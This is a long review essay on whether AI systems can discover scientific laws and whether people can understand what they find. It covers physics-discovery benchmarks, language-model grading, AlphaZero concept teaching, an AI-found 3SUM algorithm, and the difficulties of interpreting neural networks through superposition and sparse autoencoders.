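In *Explanatory Learning*, Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022) built a system whose hypotheses are sentences and tested it on a guessing game called Odeen. Each structure is a row of six places, and each place is empty or holds a red or blue square or pyramid. A secret rule might require a square somewhere to the right of a red pyramid. The player sees 32 structures, each tagged to show whether it obeys the rule, and must then tag 1,176 new ones.

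The system consists of two neural networks. One reads the 32 tagged structures and writes several hundred candidate rules. The other has learned from earlier games how to apply a written rule to a structure. The system checks every candidate against the 32 structures, keeps the one that gets the most right, and uses it to tag the new structures. A candidate stands or falls as a whole, since no weights change to rescue it. Norelli and colleagues took this idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people make conjectures and try to refute them. (Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would also generate explicit theories and weigh them against data.)

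The system found 880 of 1,132 new rules, or 77.7%. A network of similar size that tagged structures directly found 15.6%, and one that also learned to write out the rule found 22.5%. Norelli and colleagues counted a rule as found if the tags matched it better than any of the roughly 25,000 other possible rules. Tag accuracy differed much less, at 98% for the system and about 90% for the direct networks, so a network could predict nine tags in ten correctly without finding the rule.

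The network that wrote out a rule got it right only 3.5% of the time, far less often than its tags pointed to the right rule, because nothing made the words match the tags. In the two-part system, the sentence determines the tags, so anyone can change the sentence and see the predictions change, but the network that applies the sentence is still a black box.

A stricter version of the system accepted a rule only if it fitted all 32 structures. It found 861 rules, answered "unknown" for the other 271, and never gave a wrong one. Avoiding wrong answers is desirable, but it is easier in this game than in science. The researchers guaranteed that exactly one possible rule fitted the 32 examples, and they trained the networks on 1,438 other games together with their rules.

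### Experiments in altered worlds

Scientists also choose which data to collect. King and his colleagues built a robot, Adam, to study yeast genes. According to King, it was the first machine to make new discoveries by experiment. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that would tell them apart, ran those experiments and updated the probability of each hypothesis.

Researchers now use simulations, where they know the right answer, to test whether language models can do similar work. The simulated laws have to be unfamiliar, because a language model can recite the real law of gravity from memory. NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses altered versions of known laws, such as a gravity that weakens with r^1.5 instead of r². It has 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics, according to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). The model chooses inputs,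 receives the hidden law's outputs, and must state the formula. As *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, the model is given the relevant variables from the start, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can identify them, which is a hard part of discovery.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested fourteen more recent models on 118 problems from current research. For each problem they changed a published formula, for example by adding a term, and let the models query a simulation of the changed law. GPT-6 did best, recovering the full changed law on 42% of the problems. It did almost as well (39%) on problems where none of the models could recite the published formula, so memory doesn't explain its result. But memory can make a partial answer look like a discovery. On a problem about how materials absorb light, all fourteen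 models found the published formula, but none found the full changed law.

### Predicting well and explaining well

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) leaves more for the models to work out. It contains 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics. In one, the force between two particles keeps switching between attraction and repulsion. In another, ten invisible bodies pull on the visible ones. A model has up to 16 rounds to release test particles, choose when to measure them, and fit a proposed law to the noisy results. At the end it submits a short explanation and a program that predicts how particles move.

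Wiemann and colleagues score the program and the explanation separately. They run the program on new particles and measure its error. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation from 0 to 1 against a rubric that experts wrote for that world. An attempt passes if the program's squared error is below 10% of the variance in the particles' paths and the explanation scores at least 0.9.

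Claude Opus 4.7 passed 50% of the worlds at least once in five attempts, and GPT-5.5 passed 36.4%. In a single attempt, Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% on average and GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. None of the other nine models passed more than 9.1% in five attempts. GPT-5.5 predicted best, with an error of 0.002 compared with 0.01 for Opus 4.7, but its explanations scored slightly lower, at 0.59 compared with 0.61.

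Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants, fitting the data without necessarily understanding them. One piece of evidence is that GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after about four rounds while its predictions kept getting better, whereas both kept improving for Opus 4.7. The gap between 0.59 and 0.61 is not evidence of this tendency, because it is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. On real data, Huang and colleagues found an even weaker link between fit and scientific validity. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was more valid in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

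Two attempts by Opus 4.7 in the world with the switching force show how much depends on the choice of experiment. In one, it noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated, measured them over longer times, and found the law. In the other, it guessed early that the force was constant in time, then measured over shorter and shorter times, too short for the force to switch, so every result agreed with its guess. In the world with invisible bodies, Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible bodies could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. Neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 ever proposed that there were hidden bodies.

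A system can also give a good explanation but make bad predictions. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five attempts identified the force but failed because their programs mishandled a particle that passed straight through the centre.

Newer results exist for only a few of these worlds. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) let Claude Sonnet 5 reuse written lessons from its earlier experiments. Its explanation score rose from 0.516 to 0.853 in the world with the switching force, and from 0.580 to 0.916 in a world where a ring of particles circles a centre. But the lessons came from earlier attempts at the same task, so they may have contained part of the answer as well as advice on how to experiment.

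### What a language model's grade shows

When a language model scores an explanation, the score reflects that model's judgment of how well the explanation matches an answer key. Two of the examples that Wiemann and colleagues publish suggest that this judgment can be unreliable. In one world the force is "screened", meaning it fades exponentially at long range. DeepSeek-R1 described it as weakening with r^1.5. Under the rubric, mistaking the force for a generic power law earns 4 to 6 points out of 10, but the judging model gave 3.

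In the other, more serious example, an agent proposed an inverse-square force for a world whose law involves a fractional Laplacian, a generalisation of the operator that relates a field to its sources. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an average error of 0.0005, but the judge gave it 5 out of 10 for missing the fractional operator. But in two dimensions, that operator produces exactly an inverse-square force when its exponent is one half, and the tiny error suggests that it was. If so, the agent had the right law and lost marks for not naming the mathematics behind it. On Woodward's account, its explanation was as good as the official one, since both can be used to answer the same what-if questions about the two particles.

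Other evidence is more favourable to language-model judges. Huang and colleagues asked five experts to grade samples of their models' answers and compared the grades with the judges' results. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for scientific validity and 0.84 for the structure of the formula, about as high as between the experts themselves. Huang's judges had narrower questions, such as whether a formula contained a particular term, and could run code to check. Wiemann and colleagues relied on a single judge, which came from the same company as the model with the highest explanation score. They reply that this judge preferred GPT-5.5's explanations when the models had only two, four or eight rounds, which makes simple favouritism unlikely.

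Even with a perfect judge, the method can't grade an explanation of something nobody understands yet, because someone has to know the right answer to write the key. The score also doesn't show that the explanation guided the predictions. In five of the 30 attempts in which Opus 4.7 predicted badly, the main fault was that its program didn't implement the physics the model had described. A formula from symbolic regression doesn't have this problem, because the formula itself makes the predictions.

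### Finding a law without being asked

All these tests revealed to the models that there was a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also withholds that information. Its test, LongChang, places a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and tells it only to explore freely and report what it learns. One of the 15 scenes has ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law. In one scene heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another balls swap colours when they touch. The model has up to 100 turns to push, throw and hold objects, and it can build instruments such as a pendulum.

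A report counts as a discovery only if its law is correct, including the conditions under which it applies, and the recorded experiments support every claim the report makes. GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs in the altered scenes (16.7%), and the other eleven models made none.

GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5 gave the correct law about equally often, in 19.0% and 16.7% of their reports, but they differed widely in experimental support. GPT-6-Astra's claims had support in 97.6% of its reports, while the judge found none of Opus 5's reports fully supported. A supported report could still lack the full law. In one scene, GPT-6-Astra showed that the red balls it tested attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance. A single claim that goes beyond the evidence makes a whole report fail, so Opus 5's result does not mean that it was guessing. Opus 5 may also have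 made more claims, since its runs averaged 86 turns against GPT-6-Astra's 39. The judge was again a language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, and no human checked its decisions.

The best runs contain experimental reasoning. In one scene, a red and a blue ball changed colours when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. GPT-6-Astra tested this by making two red balls collide, and they stayed red, which ruled out flipping. Weaker models often failed to follow up what they saw. In another scene, a red ball started moving by itself, and Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded this but carried on with its original plan.

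Some models also reported laws that the scene did not follow. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of all reports for false or unsupported claims. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, inferred that a grey tile had low friction because a ball rolled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push. The judge rejected none of GPT-6-Astra's reports on this scene.

Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help GPT-6-Astra, which still stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions unresolved. The ability to build instruments made more difference, since the discovery rate without it was only 4.8%.

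Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-6-Astra after telling it that the laws of physics might be altered, asking it to find any changes, and giving it a clue about each scene. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6% (12 of 42 runs). With so few runs, the rise could be due to chance, and the test can't separate the effect of the explicit task from that of the clue. Even with both, GPT-6-Astra failed to identify the full law in more than two thirds of its runs, so failing to notice that there was something to explain was not its main difficulty.

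## Whether people can learn what a machine has found

When a machine produces a short law, people can read and test it. But many successful systems output only a forecast, a protein structure, a chess move or a design, and their users may learn that the output is right without learning why.

### Evidence for an opaque model

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that a model can help people understand a phenomenon even if nobody understands the model. For her the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. A network that picks out cancerous moles from photographs can be as opaque as one that predicts from photographs of faces who will commit a crime. But doctors know from biopsies that the look of a mole is a sign of cancer, while no comparable research connects faces with crime. On Sullivan's argument, only the mole network can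 therefore add to our understanding.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart objects that strong evidence for a model may show only that it tracks correlations. One of Sullivan's own examples is Deep Patient, a network that accurately predicts diseases from health records. A doctor who reads its output still doesn't know why a particular patient is ill.

Beisbart holds that to understand why something happened, a person needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct, good reasons to accept it, and the ability to draw conclusions from it, including about slightly different cases. Scientists who only run a successful network usually don't meet the first condition, because they don't know whether the network contains an explanation. Beisbart uses weather forecasting as an example. Programmers write the equations of fluid motion into a conventional forecasting program. Weyn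 and colleagues instead trained networks on past weather, with almost no meteorology built in, and the networks' forecasts were only slightly worse. Without studying such a network further, people can say only that later weather depends on earlier weather in the way the network computes, which doesn't identify a law or cause.

A defender of Sullivan could reply that scientists can answer what-if questions by changing the network's inputs and seeing what happens to its outputs. Beisbart answers that a person who needs the network for every answer doesn't understand the phenomenon. At most, the person and the network together do. That seems right for someone who only looks up answers, but the answers can also help scientists identify a cause. Knüsel and Baumberger, whose work Beisbart discusses, trained a model on global temperatures and the factors that drive them. The model reproduced the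 observed warming only when they included human influences, which suggests that those influences are a partial cause. As Beisbart points out, this inference is safe only if no other cause, missing from the model, changes at the same time. Scientists must already know a good deal about the climate to judge that.

Sullivan therefore seems right that people can learn from a model without seeing inside it. However, evidence that the model's outputs match the world supports its predictions but is not enough to support an explanation.

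AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is a good test of both positions. Laboratories can check its predictions against measured protein shapes, so the link to the phenomenon is strong. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that AlphaFold replaces the step that would have produced understanding. That criticism is fair if the question is why a protein folds as it does, because AlphaFold outputs the final shape without a theory of folding that a person could reason from.

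But this is too broad as a claim about biology. Suppose a mutation stops a drug from working, and the protein shape predicted by AlphaFold shows that the altered amino acid lies in the pocket where the drug binds. A biologist can now explain why the drug failed, and test the explanation by altering another amino acid in the same pocket. She needs the shape to be correct, but she doesn't need to know how AlphaFold arrived at it. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) classifies AlphaFold as an advanced instrument. For this purpose it is one, and Sullivan's condition is enough.

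### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, also from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays better than any person. Its network rates positions and suggests moves, and a search program uses it to explore possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters.

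They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because the stronger version's choice might depend on something it had learned late in training. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had rated lower. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the network's activations t moves into the chosen line and a lower-rated line. A concept is then a list of numbers v that solves this problem:

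minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position, so the condition requires at least as much of it at every step of the chosen line. For something AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, and minimising it sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. (A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working search has to exclude it.)

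Schut and colleagues then tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on the rest, and compared the result with that of training on random positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

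To test for novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving less than 2% of the original concepts. However, the filter only measures what shows up in human games, and a player may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

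Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. The grandmasters then saw AlphaZero's moves and continuations for those puzzles, with no name for the concept and no explanation in words. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
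| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But results this mixed, with that average, imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than they suggest.

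The researchers call the study a proof of concept, and acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's moves may simply have primed the players to look for strange ones. They think this is less likely with players of this level, who search for unusual ideas anyway. The study had no second group of grandmasters who were shown AlphaZero's moves in random positions, the comparison the researchers had used when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero. Without such a group, we can't tell whether the players learned these particular concepts or only got a better sense of how AlphaZero plays.

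The scores are also a poor measure of how much the players understood. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a square. AlphaZero planned to retreat the bishop to the same square, but first used it to provoke a black pawn into advancing. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen, which works only because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster explained that the advance spoils one of Black's plans and gives White a target. This explains the move because it identifies what would be different if the pawn had not advanced.

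But it explains only one position. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with the others on the same concept, and that their description may miss part of it. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four, so what the player learned was closer to a skill than to a principle one could tell someone else.

Whether someone gives the right answer also doesn't always show how much they understand. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint of the study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move before any teaching but missed an important queen move later in the plan. It also reports that in the final round grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played a different one, so their wrong answers may have hidden some understanding.

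### Designs that physicists can calculate

The journalist Grace Huckins points out that chess puzzles have no obvious equivalent in science, and that scientists would hardly be satisfied with methods they couldn't explain to their colleagues. She makes these points in an excerpt from her book in MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises. Huckins quotes Mario Krenn, a researcher at the University of Tübingen who uses AI to design physics experiments and expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that no physicist understands. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

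In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) describe how Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding stars produce. The program found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than designs by human experts. The physicists could confirm the improvement by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they still didn't understand why the designs worked.

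Physicists can calculate a detector's sensitivity from known laws, which is the kind of derivation that Hempel and Oppenheim asked for. But physicists still lack a description short enough to reason with. Beisbart's main worry was that nobody knows whether a network contains an explanation, whereas the detectors show that people can have all the relevant laws and still be unable to draw conclusions from them without a computer.

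Krenn answers his own worry by suggesting that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Theseus, a program he and his colleagues introduced in 2021, gives this some support. It represents experiments in quantum optics as graphs, meaning points joined by lines, and prunes each solution until little is left. One solution produced entanglement, a quantum link, between particles with two possible states. The researchers immediately saw the structure that made it work and extended it to particles with more states. This passes a test that Krenn and Champion take from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a theory when they can recognise its consequences without exact calculation. But Theseus worked because physicists had found a way to draw these experiments that makes good solutions look simple, and Krenn and Champion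 report nothing similar for the detectors.

They also propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries, draw diagrams and set exercises. The exercises would probably be the most valuable part, because a student who can predict how a modified detector will perform has shown more understanding than one who finds the explanation convincing.

### A proof that people have simplified

Mathematicians can check every step of a written proof without seeing why the result is true. Computers widen this gap between checking and understanding. Horgan's *The End of Insight* recounts that the mathematician Steven Strogatz warned in 2006 that people were becoming less able to understand why results are true, even when they could establish that the results were true. An AI-made proof from October 2026 is a good test of his warning.

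3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and many researchers had assumed that no method could do substantially better. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found one that does. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a version that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The same idea speeds up finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points, from about n³ steps to about n^2.9995. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, so anyone who trusts Lean can know without following the argument that those results hold.

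Alman and Vassilevska Williams checked the algorithm, simplified it, strengthened it and worked out why it succeeds. Earlier researchers had shown that both problems reduce to multiplying an N×D table of numbers by a D×N table, where D is much smaller than N, and reading off some of the N² entries in the result. Suppose we want N²/√D of those entries. Computing them one at a time takes about N²·√D operations, and computing the whole table takes slightly more than N². The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063.

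The new algorithm starts from a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks a large multiplication into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still, forming a tree. The new algorithm skips every branch that isn't needed to compute any of the wanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that this skips a substantial part of the tree, because each entry has only one tip to itself and shares all its other tips with many entries.

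They would not have learned this from a Lean check alone, and it helps them answer mathematical what-if questions. They had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Now they can say which features of the identity behind Coppersmith's method make the pruning work. They also know the method's limit, since this identity requires D to be at most about N^0.12.

They also generated slightly faster algorithms while working with Claude, but left these out because they were much more complicated. Someone who judged the algorithms only by speed would have kept those, just as someone who judged the orbit networks only by accuracy would have kept the one that learned ellipses. Leaving out the faster algorithms made little practical difference, because the version of the theorem that they explain in most detail applies only to tables with about 69 billion rows or more, and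 is for now valuable mostly for its idea.

*A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared in the same month and gave another simplification. A simpler proof does not necessarily explain more, but its important steps are usually easier to identify.

The work on the 3SUM proof is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Strogatz's warning. But this proof was a favourable case, because its main ingredients were decades old and its readers had already tried something similar. A proof built from unfamiliar ideas might be as hard to understand as Krenn's detectors.

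Jeannot argues that people who can't understand a theory can't spot its errors, extend it by analogy or recognise where it breaks down. Undetected errors are the least of these concerns for a proof that Lean has checked. Empirical theories have no such checker, so scientists who can't understand a theory may not notice that it has failed until its predictions go wrong.

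## Why trained weights resist explanation

Alman and Vassilevska Williams could simplify the 3SUM proof because every symbol in it had a definition. Anyone who has a trained network's weights can read every number in the file, but nobody has defined what the numbers stand for. Several things make that hard to work out, some much more serious than others.

### Variables that nobody named

In an ordinary program, a programmer decides that one variable will hold the temperature and writes the rest of the code accordingly. Nobody makes such decisions about the inside of a neural network. Because the loss depends only on the outputs, training doesn't favour a network that people can follow over one that they can't. Some researchers add a term to the loss that makes networks easier to read, for instance by pushing most weights to zero, but standard training has no such term.

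Human labels only partly explain a trained network. Someone who labels photographs determines that the third output means "dog", but not what the 417th unit in the fifth layer means. Unsupervised learning has no such labels, so a language model forms any concepts it uses between the incoming text and the predicted token without anyone naming them. Lemos and colleagues avoided this problem by designing one part of their network to act as a force, but nobody designs a language model that way.

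Different sets of weights can compute the same function. Take a layer h = f(Wx + b), whose outputs the next layer multiplies by a matrix V. If we swap two hidden units, exchanging their rows in W and b and their columns in V, the network's function doesn't change. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings, and a layer of 1,000 has more than 10^2567. If f replaces negative values with zero, we can also double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the function. For example, 3·max(0, 2x − 1) equals 1.5·max(0, 4x − 2) for every x, so a large incoming weight doesn't by itself show that a unit matters.

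Reordering and rescaling are mild obstacles. They make it pointless to compare two networks weight by weight, but a unit that detects dogs still detects dogs after we move it or double its scale. A transformer's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds its output to, poses a bigger problem. We could rotate the whole list, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same outputs, so a single number in the list need not mean anything. The hidden units inside a layer, usually called neurons, can't be rotated this way, because the network applies f to each of them separately and a rotation before f would change the result. This gives researchers a reason to expect meaning in single neurons, and they looked there first.

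### Five features in two dimensions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things with no obvious connection. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, where one neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The standard reading, given in AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, is that cats and cars share no underlying feature that would explain this, and the neuron came to respond to both by chance. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models and as a fundamental difficulty for interpreting single neurons.

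The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, which makes the features interfere with each other. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations.

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons and must store five features, each either absent (0) or present (1). Give feature k the direction

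w_k = (cos 72°k, sin 72°k)

so that the five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon. The layer's activations are the sum of the arrows for the features that are present. To read off feature j, the next layer takes the product of w_j with that sum. The product of an arrow with itself is 1, with either neighbour it is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and with either of the other two it is cos 144° ≈ −0.81. These unwanted contributions are the interference.

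| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the network now subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative values with zero, only the correct feature remains in the first row. In the second row, both features remain, but their values are too high. In the third row, the network outputs zero for both features that are present and a positive value for feature 2, which is absent.

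How much this interference matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about one input in a thousand. A network that represented only two features, at right angles, would have no interference, but it would miss at least one feature in about 3% of inputs, roughly thirty times as often. If each feature were present in half of inputs, 81% of inputs would contain at least two, so the pentagon would be a poor choice.

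In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and published the results in the Transformer Circuits Thread. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Larger layers have room for far more features. In 1,000 dimensions, the product of two random arrows of length 1 is typically about 0.03. If k other features are present, their combined interference is typically about √(k/1000). For 50 features this is 0.22, which is still small enough for a threshold to remove. A layer could therefore hold many more features than it has neurons if only a few are present at a time.

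Researchers trying to explain the network can't tell what it is representing from single neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a network represents "dog" with neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0, and "apple" with A at 1 and B at 0.5. Neuron A is active for both, so researchers have to look at the combination to tell them apart. In a network with thousands of neurons, they would have to find the right combinations without knowing how many there are.

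But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which people observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. For example, two neurons could store two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both features, but the features would not interfere because their directions are at right angles, and two neurons provide enough dimensions for both.

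### Several rules for one answer

A network might be hard to explain even if we could interpret every neuron perfectly, because many of its behaviours depend on several overlapping rules of thumb. In Othello-GPT, for example, Singh and colleagues found that switching off the neurons for one rule that supported a move rarely stopped the model from predicting that move.

Language models seem to recall facts in a similar way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, traced how models complete factual statements. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Some neurons might respond to the tower's name, others to French landmarks in general,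 and others to any question about a famous city, with each making "Paris" slightly more likely.

Redundancy makes experiments harder to interpret. If two groups of neurons can each produce "Paris" alone, switching off either one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. The full explanation of a network is also long. Newton's law replaces a table of planetary positions with one line, whereas an explanation made of forty rules of thumb needs all forty and how strongly each one counts. Some of the rules may give different answers on an unusual input, and someone who knows only the strongest few could predict the wrong one.

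### Searching for the smallest explanation

The effect of one neuron depends on which others are active, so researchers would ideally test neurons in groups. But the number of possible groups doubles with each added neuron, so a network of only 60 neurons has 2^60, about a billion billion.

In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied, among other problems, how hard it is to find the smallest set of neurons that still gives a network's output on one input when all the other neurons are off. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve it quickly for every network under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general method. They proved similar results for many related problems, and many stay hard even if a set close to the smallest is acceptable.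 If the set has to work for every possible input, even checking a proposed set is hard, because nobody can run the network on all inputs.

These worst-case results show that any fast method will fail on some networks, but not that the networks people train are among them. Scheduling is NP-hard in general, yet companies solve large scheduling problems every day because real timetables have structure that the worst cases lack. The theorems don't settle whether trained networks also have helpful structure or whether their overlapping rules of thumb make them unusually difficult to explain.

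They also leave open whether anyone needs the smallest set. Adolfi and colleagues found that it is easy to solve a weaker problem, which is to find a set of neurons that is enough to produce the output and has at least one neuron it can't do without. The search puts the neurons in any order and switches off the first half. If the output stays the same, it switches off more, and if the output changes, it switches some back on, halving the range each time. It stops at a neuron whose removal changes the output, and the neurons still on at that point form the set. For a million neurons, this takes only about 20 runs. However, the set may be much larger than necessary, sometimes too large to understand, and starting from a different order can give a different set.

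### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who accepted superposition needed a way to recover the features from the neurons. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It expands each list of activations x into a much longer list h in which most numbers are zero, and then rebuilds x from h:

h = max(0, W_e·x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d·h + b_d

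Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σh_i. The first term is the error of the reconstruction x̂, and the second is the sum of the numbers in h, weighted by λ. Each column of W_d is a direction in the activations, and researchers usually fix its length at 1 so that training can't shrink the sum just by lengthening the columns.

The pentagon shows why this can work. The arrow at 72° is (0.31, 0.95). An autoencoder with columns along only the two axes would need coefficients of 0.31 and 0.95 to represent it, which sum to 1.26. With a column along the arrow itself, it would need only one coefficient of 1. The penalty is therefore lower when the columns match the five true directions, as long as the features usually appear one at a time.

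The output is a dictionary of candidate features. For each one, people or language models read the inputs that activate it most and write a label. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that the method split some of the model's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron covered. Anthropic also found features for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, and when researchers amplified them, Claude brought up the bridge in all its answers. That is better evidence than a label because it shows that changing the features changed the behaviour.

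Several of the method's serious weaknesses follow from its objective. The Stanford researcher Chris Potts describes one in his notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a song about interpretability that he released in June 2026. An autoencoder always loses some information, because a shorter description of x leaves more of it out. The lost information is evidently important to the model. In 2024, Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer makes a language model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

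The other weakness Potts describes is that the objective doesn't determine a single set of features. The penalty is the same whether a concept has strength 1 in one column or strength 0.5 in each of two identical columns. The penalty can even favor misleading features. If one column stands for "animal" and another for "dog", an input about a dog activates both. The autoencoder can lower the penalty by building the animal part into the "dog" column and leaving "animal" at zero for dogs. Someone who read the label "animal" would then wrongly expect that column to be active for dogs.

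The features an autoencoder finds also change from one training run to the next. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features were common to different runs. The other 70% could still describe something real about the model, but the list from any one run is not the definitive set of the model's features.

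The method may also find legible features where there is nothing to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained signals that seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because their analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An untrained network still passes on patterns in its input, so a feature that responds to French text may reflect the text more than anything the network learned. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives, and a random network is an obvious one.

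Potts says that for about ten months, from May 2024 to March 2025, many people treated sparse autoencoders as the whole of interpretability. He argues that the field had little experimental evidence for that enthusiasm and then turned against the method just as abruptly. Autoencoders had done worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of how well researchers can steer a model's behaviour, though a later paper reports that they can outperform those baselines. Potts helped create AxBench, so he is not neutral. He also estimates that the computing for training Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, cost $210,000 to $350,000, and argues that for the price of one large autoencoder researchers could train thousands of small classifiers for concepts they choose.

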